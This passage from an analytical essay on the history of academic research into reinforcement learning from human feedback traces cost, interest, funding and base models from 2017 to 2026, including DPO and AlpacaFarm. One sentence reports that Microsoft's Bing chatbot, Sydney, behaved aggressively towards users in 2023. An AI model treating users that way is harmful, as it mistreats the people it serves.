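There are good reasons to doubt that size alone caused the tax. Models with 52 billion parameters had written almost all the replies in the comparisons, so the reward model had seen little text of the kind a small model writes. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible cause. Lambert's textbook says that preference data works best when it comes from the model being trained or a closely related one, though he notes that the evidence for this is not well documented. If this is right, a university that trained GPT-J on Anthropic's comparisons would have had unsuitable data as well as a small model. It could have tested this by collecting a few thousand comparisons of GPT-J's own replies.

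The tests may also have exaggerated the contrast. For multiple-choice questions, Anthropic listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. RLHF training was also less stable on small models, and Anthropic left a 3-billion-parameter programming model out of its results because the team could not train it stably.

A large model was not enough by itself to avoid the alignment tax. Before OpenAI mixed in pretraining data, even the largest InstructGPT model's scores fell on several tests, including HellaSwag. Anthropic's two largest models improved on HellaSwag even though Anthropic did not mix in pretraining data, but the two companies used different labels, prompts and training settings.

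People could also prefer a small model after RLHF even if its test scores fell. Bai and colleagues were surprised that labellers saw improvement in models more than 50 times smaller than their largest one, even with reward models trained on the largest model's replies. Huang and colleagues later found that RLHF improved summaries from open models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters enough to beat OpenAI's published 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both open models are below the size at which Anthropic found that RLHF stopped lowering test scores. A researcher studying people's preferences could therefore have used a small model, but one studying whether RLHF damages a model's other abilities had a real reason to want a large one.

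Anthropic also found that, during much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explained that if training moves the model a small distance d, the reward changes in proportion to d, but the KL divergence changes in proportion to d². When the team used the same reward models, the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel, so they conjectured that a small training run might predict the result of a large one. With the public comparisons and a few sizes of GPT-2 or OPT, an academic group could have tested this conjecture for far less than the cost of training an assistant.

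These results support Bai and colleagues' warning against relying on small models when the aim is to measure side effects. They support it less for studies of labellers, reward models or the training process, where much of the uncertainty was about things researchers could observe in a small model.

### How long a response should take

None of the academic projects described here trained on Anthropic's comparisons. This is not strong evidence against the labels-and-models explanation, because the seven and a half months between Anthropic's release and ChatGPT's were roughly one conference cycle. NeurIPS closed its submissions in May 2022, about five weeks after Anthropic's release. ICLR closed in late September and announced its decisions after ChatGPT had come out. A student who found the dataset in the summer and started a new project could easily have published nothing by November.

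Some groups published preprints quickly. Researchers at New York University published experiments with written feedback about three months after OpenAI announced InstructGPT. But they used OpenAI's paid service and ordinary fine-tuning, so they did not have to build a reinforcement learning system for a large model.

trlX gives a better idea of the delay for a project that did. Weights & Biases published *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial that uses the library to repeat OpenAI's work on summaries, in January 2023, about three months after the library's code came out. In December 2023, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues reported results in *trlX* on two tasks with public preference data, including Anthropic's. They said that PPO quickly becomes hard to implement and scale up for large models, and that simpler methods that learn from saved data gave competitive results.

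If a group with working code needed three months to produce a tutorial and 14 months to produce a conference paper, the absence of academic papers using the dataset by November 2022 would be unsurprising even if researchers had badly wanted to write them.

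## What researchers, companies and funders wanted

Seven and a half months is too short a period to infer a lack of interest from a lack of papers. Supporting the demand-side explanation requires evidence of what people said they wanted and what they paid for before ChatGPT made the subject famous.

### Doubts about the cost

Paul Christiano recalled in 2023 that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, and so took little interest in the harder problems beyond that. He said many researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, thought the same.

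Researchers were not interested because they believed they probably could not afford the method, so a belief about supply reduced demand. Suppose a researcher thinks a result would be worth ten months of her time, but sees only a one-in-ten chance that the method is affordable. The expected benefit is worth one month, so she picks another topic. A survey would record her as uninterested. Cheaper labels would not change her mind unless she heard about them, and neither would an argument that the problem is important, because she already agrees. She needs a convincing demonstration that the method is affordable.

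The 2017 experiments were partly meant as a demonstration. Christiano had considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have shown that agents could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The human labels for an Atari run cost about $36.

Interest rose soon afterwards among specialists in games and robotics, as would be expected if mistaken beliefs about cost had been the main obstacle. Language researchers had better reason to think human feedback was expensive, because OpenAI's work on summaries took thousands of hours of labelling. In October 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues still gave cost as their reason for using mostly automatic rewards, although a reward model avoids most of the expense.

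Christiano's account, published about six years later, is his recollection of conversations with people he happened to know. It is good evidence that the doubt existed, but not of how common it was.

### Whether the method was worth money

Christiano was defending his early work against the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI by making it more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with him in the comments. Their argument was about companies, but it also bears on universities, because students can get jobs and professors can get industry funding by working on a method that companies badly want.

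Habryka argued that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck, and that others would not soon have removed it. As evidence, he wrote that no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities, except Anthropic, had built its own RLHF system. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

DeepMind is a counterexample to Habryka's claim. It helped run the 2017 experiments, and its teams led three of the ten company papers that Kirk and colleagues used as illustrations. But DeepMind wasn't independent of OpenAI's work, since Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger team on language models, later moved there. A narrower version of the claim is therefore well supported, namely that most of the early systems came from a small network of people who had worked together. That suggests a shortage of expertise, a supply-side obstacle even for rich companies.

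Christiano replied that others would have built RLHF once it mattered commercially. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had guessed that without Christiano, a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality to the 2020 summarization work might not have appeared for another year or so. By July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, Meta had collected human preferences and trained its own reward models for *Llama 2*. Meta's speed supports Christiano's view that a large company could do this when it wanted to. But Meta could read what OpenAI and Anthropic had published, so its example does not show how long a company would have needed without their publications.

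They also disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Habryka called it approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and he thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, people were impressed because ChatGPT was easy to use and because they had not noticed how good language models had become.

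OpenAI's products support Christiano on this point. For most of 2022, the best InstructGPT model on sale was davinci-002, which had no reinforcement learning stage. If RLHF had been the obvious commercial bottleneck, OpenAI, which knew the method best, would probably have sold a model trained with it sooner. However, OpenAI trained davinci-002 partly on samples that people had rated highly, so human judgements were useful to the business before reinforcement learning was. A university could have copied this simpler method without getting PPO to work.

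Habryka found another argument in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. He thought Microsoft had probably used supervised training without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Both were guessing how Microsoft had trained the model.

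Another suggestion from the comments is that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, Habryka and Christiano could both be partly right. Preventing rare, embarrassing answers matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, but a university group comparing average scores on a few hundred test prompts might hardly see the benefit.

The last premise is that other developers' lack of interest showed RLHF lacked commercial value, an inference Habryka remembered Christiano making. This only follows if those developers knew about the method, judged its value correctly and were able to build it. Christiano's own testimony gives a reason to doubt this, because a field that could be wrong about the cost of human feedback could also be wrong about its commercial value. In his reply, Christiano said his team had been working on RLHF before it was "a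 big deal commercially", and he did not rely on the inference.

The two men therefore agree that few companies were pursuing RLHF before ChatGPT, though they disagree about whether those companies were making a mistake. In March 2021, Cotra estimated total spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, and guessed that projects centred on human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions. She also wrote that only a few organisations offered jobs in the kind of work she was proposing, so a doctoral student who specialised in RLHF that year could not have counted on many employers competing to hire her.

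Weak commercial demand does not usually keep academics away from a subject, though. Toner and Acharya found about 5,000 papers in their interpretability groups, although few companies were selling interpretability in those years. Academics could also have left RLHF to industry because they expected companies to want it eventually. Cotra answered the objections that making models more useful was suspiciously close to maximizing profit and that companies would do it anyway.

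Cotra described another obstacle that is hard to classify as supply or demand. When almost nobody works in an area, a newcomer has no mentor, no experienced people to hire and no ready audience. She thought each new person in this kind of research still made it more attractive to the next. Such a field can stay small for years even if many people would enjoy working in it, then grow quickly after a modest push.

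### A funder's offer

In her March 2021 post, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy was not seeking grant applications on the topic, but it began inviting them seven months later. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which also appeared on LessWrong on 28 October 2021, offered grants of up to $1 million over two years and was open to applicants from universities, companies or neither. The four research directions it named were "techniques for enhancing human feedback", measuring risks, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI.

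This is clear evidence of scientific demand, since no product depended on the results. But the funder wanted something more ambitious than a repetition of OpenAI's work. Cotra, in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, set out the problem for applicants: ordinary human feedback fails when a model's actions are too complicated for people to understand. She asked, for example, how people could train a model to translate accurately into a language they did not know. She suggested several approaches:

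- training a second model to point out flaws in the first one's answers, or to find relevant information for the human judge
- splitting a hard judgement into smaller questions
- training on judgements that people made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then testing whether the model did well by the standards of people who had thought for five hours
- automatically discarding human judgements that were probably wrong, or giving more weight to those that were probably right

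The last of these suited a small group using OpenAI's public comparisons. The first two resembled the methods that Christiano said had not worked well with GPT-3. Open Philanthropy was therefore asking academics to do some of the work that most needed better base models. It named GPT-2 and GPT-J as public models that applicants could use, and offered to pay for fine-tuning larger models through OpenAI's service.

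The response suggests that money could attract capable academics. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records awards of $14,459,002 in April 2022 and names 24 recipients. The average was therefore about $600,000, or less if the list is incomplete. Seven of the recipients were working on human feedback, as many as in any other direction. Six of these were at universities:

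| Researcher | University |
|---|---|
| Yoav Artzi | Cornell |
| Samuel Bowman | New York University |
| Greg Durrett | Texas at Austin |
| Faramarz Fekri | Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Mohit Iyyer | Massachusetts, Amherst |
| Victor Veitch | Chicago |

The seventh, Gabriel Recchia, was listed without an institution. A later list from Open Philanthropy, updated in March 2024, has Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois in his place and gives a total of $15,700,072.

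At the prices estimated above, OpenAI's 2020 comparisons and its largest summarization run would have cost about $75,000 together, or one-eighth of an average grant. A recipient could have paid for a replication and several failed attempts and still had most of the money left for salaries. The grants are therefore hard to use as a test, because they both showed that somebody wanted the research and paid for the compute, labels and staff to do it. If the recipients had then written many RLHF papers, either the demand or the money could have been the cause.

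They had little time to write any before ChatGPT came out, about seven months after the awards. The best-documented work from this period is by Bowman's group at New York University, which tested a simple form of debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people who knew a long text write two arguments for each multiple-choice question, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text saw both arguments and chose an answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. In October 2022 the team reported a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, which added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

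The first debate paper appeared in the same month as the awards, so the grant cannot have prompted it. Bowman had already begun the kind of work the funder was supporting. The experiments are evidence against the idea that academics had to wait for better models. People wrote the arguments, so the team could study whether debate helps a human judge before any model could debate well. However, the experiments used no reward model or reinforcement learning, so they count as research on human feedback in Open Philanthropy's sense but not as adoption of RLHF.

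At least one researcher funded under another direction later worked directly on RLHF. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, whose grant came under truthful and honest AI, was a senior member of the AlpacaFarm team in 2023. ChatGPT had changed everyone's incentives by then, so his later work is not evidence of what the grants would have achieved alone.

The date of the call may matter more than its results. It came more than four years after the 2017 paper and more than a year after OpenAI published its comparisons. Academics had already been receiving public money before 2019 for work on learning from feedback in translation and summarization, but a university group that wanted $500,000 in 2020 to study how people might supervise language models would have found it harder to know where to apply.

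### What language researchers cared about

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed language researchers in the middle of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, on questions they were arguing about. Its 327 respondents had all recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. They made up about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified, and 73 per cent of them worked in academia. The sample overrepresented Americans and probably Twitter users.

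The survey asked whether people agreed with 32 statements, none of which was about learning from human feedback or preferences. The organisers had looked for issues that the field often discussed and publicly disagreed about. Five of the 11 organisers, including Bowman, had worked on the first debate paper, so they knew that people were studying human feedback. The topic's absence from the survey suggests that it was not a common subject of dispute in early 2022, although researchers can be interested in a topic without arguing about it.

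The answers help to explain how academics might have regarded a method from OpenAI:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% |
| Private firms have too much influence | 74% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence, and its risks, should be a significant priority | 58% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% |

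Among academics, 82 per cent thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 per cent of respondents in industry. People who held this view also tended to think the field focused too much on scale (correlation 0.43). Someone with both opinions could easily have grouped RLHF with the expensive company projects they disliked.

Yet the evidence suggests that researchers should have liked RLHF. OpenAI's summarization work had shown that human feedback could improve a small model more than a tenfold increase in size. The method also offered an alternative to ROUGE and similar scores, which should have appealed to the 88 per cent of survey respondents who were tired of chasing benchmarks. It seems likely that most researchers had not thought much about RLHF, and the survey gives no sign that they had rejected it on principle.

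The respondents also misjudged one another's views. On average they expected 47 per cent of their colleagues to believe that scaling could solve practically any important problem, nearly three times the true figure. They expected 65 per cent to say that the field focused too much on benchmarks, when 88 per cent did. Michael and colleagues point out that young researchers may avoid a subject they consider important if they think reviewers do not value it. Demand for research can therefore be weak in practice even when many people privately want the results. A student with an idea for replacing ROUGE with human judgements probably underestimated how many researchers would be sympathetic.

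Some of RLHF's early supporters wanted it for safety, but most of the field had not encountered that argument. In October 2021, Bowman wrote that, judging from discussions at conferences, a fairly large majority of active NLP researchers were unaware of the arguments about AI risk, or at least did not see how they applied to language models. This is one person's impression. It is consistent with the finding a few months later that 58 per cent wanted more attention to artificial general intelligence, because people can agree that a subject matters without knowing the technical proposals for dealing with it. A language researcher who did not know those proposals would have seen RLHF mainly as a difficult way to produce better summaries.

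### Why academics took up instruction tuning

Academics adopted instruction tuning in the same years, using open models that were also available for research on human feedback. Researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute released Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks with written definitions, in April 2021. BigScience released T0, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, that October. The larger Super-NaturalInstructions project of 2022 used T5 at the same size. So the lack of a base model cannot explain why academics adopted instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning from human feedback.

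Academics were also unusually quick with Natural Instructions, which came out about five months before Google's first paper on its FLAN models. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found that companies published on trending topics about two years earlier than academics on average. That figure is rough, because they tracked only two terms, "adversarial" and "reinforcement". A two-year delay after OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries would put an academic response around September 2022, and Ramamurthy and colleagues released their library in October. Part of the apparent neglect of RLHF may therefore be the usual delay.

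The rest may be because academics found instruction tuning more interesting than RLHF, because its data was easier to get, or because its training was simpler. Dividing RLHF into its two stages helps separate these explanations. The table shows what a university had at the end of 2021, with memory figures calculated by the same rule as before.

| Work | Public data | Memory at 11 billion parameters | Free measure of success |
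|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Existing datasets for many tasks | 176 GB | Overlap with reference answers |
| Training a reward model | 64,832 comparisons of summaries | 176 GB | Accuracy on human choices kept out of training |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | The same comparisons | 396 GB | None that tracked what readers preferred |

Simpler training explains much of the last row. PPO needed more than twice the memory and could fail in many ways, and a team then had to pay people to read the results. The obvious alternative was to collect more supervised data, and Ramamurthy and colleagues wrote that the field had little consensus on whether reinforcement learning was worth considering at all by comparison.

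Difficulty alone does not explain why academics seem to have published little about reward models in 2021. Training a reward model is much like training an instruction-tuned model and needs no more memory, and testing one is free. The labels had been online since September 2020.

OpenAI's comparisons covered only summaries, while instruction tuning could draw on datasets for translation, question answering and dozens of other tasks. This difference explains why academics did not build an open InstructGPT in 2021, but not why so few examined the comparisons that already existed.

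The remaining factor is interest, where instruction tuning had advantages. It addressed whether a model could do tasks it had not been trained on, a question researchers already cared about. It also let many people contribute a little, since a student could write the definition of one task for a class project. The resulting paper would include a new dataset and a table of automatic scores, a format reviewers knew well. Researchers submitting a paper on reward models for Reddit summaries would first have had to persuade reviewers that the subject mattered.

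Language researchers had, however, worked for years on automatic measures that agree with human judgements better than BLEU does. One of these, BLEURT, is a BERT model further trained on human ratings, so it is very close to a reward model. Ramamurthy and colleagues treat BLEURT and OpenAI's reward models as examples of the same thing. Most of the field used such models to grade finished systems, and few people trained a system to score well on them. The Darmstadt group had done so for summaries in 2019, in a project small enough for a desktop computer, using published ratings.

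One group took up the two methods in an order that fits this account. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, worked on Natural Instructions in 2021, its larger successor in April 2022 and the reinforcement learning library in October 2022. Her colleagues had access to large models throughout, but the group began with the method that suited the field's habits and took up reinforcement learning about 18 months later, before ChatGPT was released.

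## What changed first after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its announcement credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. Even journalists already knew about training chatbots with human feedback. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, mentioned that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, another chatbot trained this way. But anyone with an OpenAI account could try ChatGPT for free.

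Over the next six months, companies and universities supplied most of what academic groups had lacked.

| Date | Release | Developer | What it gave academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Proof that people wanted the result, but no weights, data or code |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | A stronger base model in sizes a university could fine-tune |
| 13 March 2023 | Alpaca | Stanford | A cheap way to make instruction data |
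| April 2023 | DeepSpeed-Chat | Microsoft | Faster code for all three stages of InstructGPT |
| May 2023 | AlpacaFarm | Stanford | Simulated labels, automatic evaluation and tested code |
| May 2023 | Direct preference optimization | Stanford | Training on comparisons without reinforcement learning |

Interest therefore rose about twelve weeks before better open models arrived. Academics would probably have started work in those weeks with the models they already had if they had mainly lacked interest, or waited for LLaMA if they had mainly lacked a good base model.

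### Twelve weeks with the old models

In *Aligning Open Language Models*, a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Lambert remembers several meetings where people urged one another to build an open ChatGPT. Many of them were still learning the basics, such as how a dialogue agent differs from a model that predicts text, so their enthusiasm would take time to lead to papers.

Two preference-learning projects from the University of California, Berkeley, appeared in February 2023, before LLaMA. One was *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to learn from feedback without the extra networks that PPO needs. They asked a model to answer a question correctly. If it got the answer wrong, they changed the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, so that the instruction matched the output, and trained the model on the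 pair with ordinary supervised learning. This let the model learn from its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. On 12 reasoning tasks, such as counting objects and working out dates, the method beat PPO by 11.2 per cent on average and training on correct answers alone by 32.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used Google's Flan-T5, which was released before ChatGPT. They checked the answers with a program instead of using human judgements, because they considered most human-feedback data "hard to collect".

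The other Berkeley method, Chain of Hindsight, did use human judgements. It turns each comparison into text that contains a worse answer and a better one, with a description of each. The model trains on this text and learns to produce the better answer when asked for it. The team trained GPT-J on public comparisons, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAI's judgements of summaries, and reported better summaries than with supervised training or RLHF.

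So academics could develop new ways to learn from feedback without LLaMA. It is much harder to say whether ChatGPT prompted them to do so. GPT-J and both sets of comparisons were all public by April 2022. Chain of Hindsight appeared ten months later, which is an ordinary length for a project. It could be a response to Anthropic's dataset that would have been written even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

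Zhang and colleagues had to submit their paper sooner after ChatGPT's release. It appeared at ICML 2023, whose submission deadline was in late January, eight weeks after the release. A fast team can do a project in eight weeks, but this one may well have started earlier. The introduction mentions OpenAI's chatbot, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT prompted the project, since researchers often write introductions last. Pieter Abbeel, a senior researcher on both projects, had also been publishing on human feedback for years.

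If the work began before December, it is not an effect of ChatGPT but evidence that specialists were already becoming more interested, perhaps because of InstructGPT. Work by newcomers would be a better test of ChatGPT's effect, but few could have finished anything by late February. In their review, Kirk and colleagues found only three papers from the first weeks of 2023.

### A better base model

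In 2023, Meta AI offered LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, saying it wanted to help researchers who lacked large amounts of infrastructure (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Meta had trained the models on far more text than was usual for their size, with 1 trillion tokens for the smallest and 1.4 trillion for the two largest. The LLaMA paper, as quoted by Willison (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU.

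Like Meta's earlier OPT family, LLaMA included a version with 13 billion parameters. It gave researchers a better model that took the same memory to fine-tune.

Researchers had to apply for access to LLaMA, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Groups that tuned the model could publish only the difference between their parameters and Meta's, and users then had to run a script to combine that difference with Meta's parameters. Lambert found this frustrating, but he says none of the later open work would have happened without LLaMA.

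Seventeen days after LLaMA's release, a Stanford group published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a version of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. The group started with 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's davinci-003 write the rest for less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

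The announcement from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) directly supports the base-model explanation. It says that academic research on instruction-following models had been difficult because no easily accessible model came close to davinci-003. It also says that groups on an academic budget had trouble getting a strong pretrained model and good instruction data, and that LLaMA solved the first problem.

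The timing supports this account. OpenAI had been selling davinci-003 since late November, so a university could have generated the same data in December and used it to train GPT-J. Dolly, a later model, was one of EleutherAI's Pythia models tuned partly on answers written by people. Lambert thinks the base model probably accounts for much of Dolly's weak performance.

The Stanford team, however, trained Alpaca with supervised fine-tuning only, without the comparisons or reward model used in RLHF. The evidence that it performed about as well as davinci-003 was thin. In a blind test, five student authors preferred Alpaca 90 times and davinci-003 89 times. Paid workers in a later study preferred Alpaca only 41 per cent of the time.

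Interest also helped to create labels. Volunteers in Open Assistant, a community project, wrote prompts and answers in many languages and gave them ratings that could serve as preferences. Lambert calls the project probably the busiest effort of the period to collect human data. It needed no new technique, so a similar project could have run in 2021 if enough people had wanted to take part.

### Faster reinforcement learning

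In April 2023, Microsoft's DeepSpeed group announced software that included the stage Alpaca had left out (DeepSpeed, 2023). A single script runs the whole InstructGPT recipe. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) later described how the software works.

Most of the saving comes from writing answers faster. In the benchmark, writing accounts for only about 20 per cent of the computation in the PPO stage, but it can take up much of the time. The model has to run once for each of 256 tokens, and much of each run is spent loading parameters from memory. The software switches the model between an arrangement suited to writing and one suited to training. On eight A100s, it ran 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI, a competing system, and 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as a standard Hugging Face set-up.

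Yao and colleagues gave these times and cloud prices for the PPO stage on eight 80-gigabyte A100s:

| Model | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.1 hours | $132 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 9 hours | $290 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 18 hours | $580 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 2.1 days | $1,620 |

They also reported that a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could train the 13-billion-parameter model. PPO with four networks of that size normally needs about 468 gigabytes. Part of the reduction came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes most of a model's parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

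The prices make the software look a little better than it was, because the answers were short and the reward model in the worked examples had only 350 million parameters. Yao and colleagues measured speed but illustrated quality only with a sample conversation, so their results don't show that a university would have got a good assistant for $290.

All of these models belonged to the older OPT family, so the saving did not depend on LLaMA. Better code could have made RLHF much cheaper a year earlier if someone with the right engineering skills had wanted to write it.

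Low cost was still not enough to bring in users. Lambert, who worked at Hugging Face in 2023, recalls that his team made it possible to run RLHF on models with 7 billion parameters, perhaps even on a consumer graphics card. Weeks later, nobody had used the release to train a really good model. He now suspects that LoRA itself makes good results harder to get.

### AlpacaFarm and the cost of trying things out

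Most of the Alpaca team also worked on AlpacaFarm, which came out in May. AlpacaFarm listed three obstacles: costly annotation, no automated evaluation and no validated implementations. The need for a base model, which had been first on the Alpaca team's list in March, was no longer included. Neither list mentioned compute, and most of the training methods tested in AlpacaFarm took less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs.

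Dubois and colleagues addressed the first two obstacles by replacing people with commercial language models. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human judges 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 per cent), but its judgements were too consistent. With human labels, too much training against the reward model makes the outputs worse, as OpenAI had found with summaries. This decline did not appear with GPT-4's labels, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that training could safely continue much longer. They therefore built 13 simulated judges with different prompts and underlying models and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, and the decline returned.

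| Task | Paid workers | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons for training | $3,000 | $60 |
| Testing one model on 805 instructions | $242 | about $10 |

Neither price for human testing looks prohibitive for a single experiment, but a group trying 11 methods with five settings each would have paid about $13,300, compared with about $530 for simulated testing.

The cheap simulated judges ranked 11 systems in almost the same order as human judges did (a correlation of 0.98). Their comparisons were much less useful for training a finished product. People preferred the starting model to davinci-003 44 per cent of the time. PPO with the 10,000 human comparisons raised this to 55 per cent, while PPO with the noisy simulated comparisons resulted in 43 per cent.

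AlpacaFarm also supplied working versions of six methods. One of them, the Allen Institute's Quark, had slightly beaten PPO at making GPT-2 less toxic, but in AlpacaFarm it did no better than the supervised model it started from. Tests on small models with automatic rewards could therefore have misled academics about which methods would work for a general assistant.

Academic groups could not use this remedy in 2020, because it depends on a commercial model that is much more capable than the one being trained and can take the place of a person.

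### Training without the reinforcement learning loop

Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplied a simpler way to do the training itself. It comes from another Stanford team, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They rearranged the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, the same one that Korbak and colleagues had compared to Bayes' rule, to express the reward in terms of the model:

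r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The constant Z is very hard to calculate, because it adds up every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [log(π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/ρ(B|x))]))

Engineers can therefore train the language model directly on comparisons, as they would otherwise train a reward model. If people chose A over B, training makes A more probable and B less so, with larger adjustments when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A 20 times as probable as it was at the start, while B's probability has not changed. The predicted chance that people prefer A is then about 57 per cent.

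Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, no network to estimate scores and no generation of new answers during training. By the same memory rule used for PPO, training GPT-J with DPO would need about 108 gigabytes instead of 216. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training more stable and much easier to implement.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews with GPT-2, on Reddit summaries with GPT-J and OpenAI's 2020 comparisons, and on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 rated the DPO summaries better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. Human volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58 per cent of comparisons. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers.

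The comparison with DPO may have been unfair to PPO. "Direct Preference Optimization" found no settings at which a public PPO dialogue model beat the untuned Pythia model, which suggests that PPO was still unreliable outside the large companies. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, DPO and PPO had the same win rate, 46.8 per cent.

"Direct Preference Optimization", the best-known academic contribution of the period, did not use LLaMA. GPT-2, GPT-J and the summary comparisons had all been public since 2021 or earlier, and Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the ideal model from older work. GPT-4 was new and made testing convenient, but volunteers could have judged a few hundred summaries in 2021. A shortage of models, labels or compute therefore can't explain why nobody published the method two years sooner. An earlier discovery would have been more likely if more people had been thinking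 about the problem, but one late idea is weak evidence about a whole field, since good ideas often come late for no particular reason.

### Eleven months to a response

DPO took time to spread, even though it was simple. Lambert says everyone in his circle read the DPO paper in May but didn't know what to do with it, and they nearly lost hope. The first widely admired model trained with DPO, Hugging Face's Zephyr, came about four months later. It used a newer base model from Mistral, a new set of comparisons written by AI, and an unusually low learning rate. The Allen Institute then applied DPO to a model with 70 billion parameters.

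In October 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* that fundamental research on RLHF was only then accelerating, which he had expected since early that year. He counted 75 ICLR submissions that mentioned RLHF, enough that he no longer thought it worthwhile to read every paper. He still compared the work on training methods to the "very early days of a field".

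This is one specialist's impression, and a paper can mention RLHF without studying it. But if it is roughly right, academics took almost eleven months after ChatGPT, and eight after LLaMA, to respond in large numbers. Conditions were unusually favourable by then, with companies releasing tools and competing for staff. Lambert noted that even Cohere, which had been sceptical of RLHF, was now trying hard to hire engineers for it.

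A lag of that length easily accounts for the months between Anthropic's dataset and ChatGPT, but not for the whole period after September 2020, when OpenAI released its summary comparisons. Researchers had those comparisons for more than two years before ChatGPT, over twice as long as the later response took.

Reputation probably caused part of the delay. Lambert quotes Meta's Llama 2 team as saying that reinforcement learning "seemed a somewhat shadowy field for those in the NLP research community". The same team reported that it was highly effective and saved time and money. Language researchers could have learned this from OpenAI's papers in 2020 or 2022, but many seem to have believed it only after ChatGPT.

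### Who supplies the methods now

By 2026, the subject was no longer neglected. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, a University of Melbourne study, Pan (2026) screened preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 1,598 that proposed a general method for training language models with reinforcement learning, including methods whose reward does not come from people. The quarterly number rose from 72 to 386 over five quarters.

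Few of these methods reach the software people use. Pan searched the code of seven open-source training libraries, including TRL, and found only 37 of the 1,598 methods, or 2.3 per cent, in any of them.

Companies contribute to most of this research and to nearly all of the methods that the libraries adopt. Among methods from 2025, 90 per cent of the adopted papers had at least one industry author, compared with 64 per cent of a random sample of the others. Applied to all 769 methods from that year, these shares imply that a library adopted about 5.6 per cent of the methods with an industry author and 1.1 per cent of those without. Many papers with an industry author also have university authors, so the figures do not measure what academics contribute to joint work.

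Rejection by library maintainers explains little of the difference. Maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no library included, and about 95 per cent of those methods never came up in the libraries' public discussions. Academics also didn't fall behind because they kept their code private, since 44 per cent of both adopted papers and others released training code.

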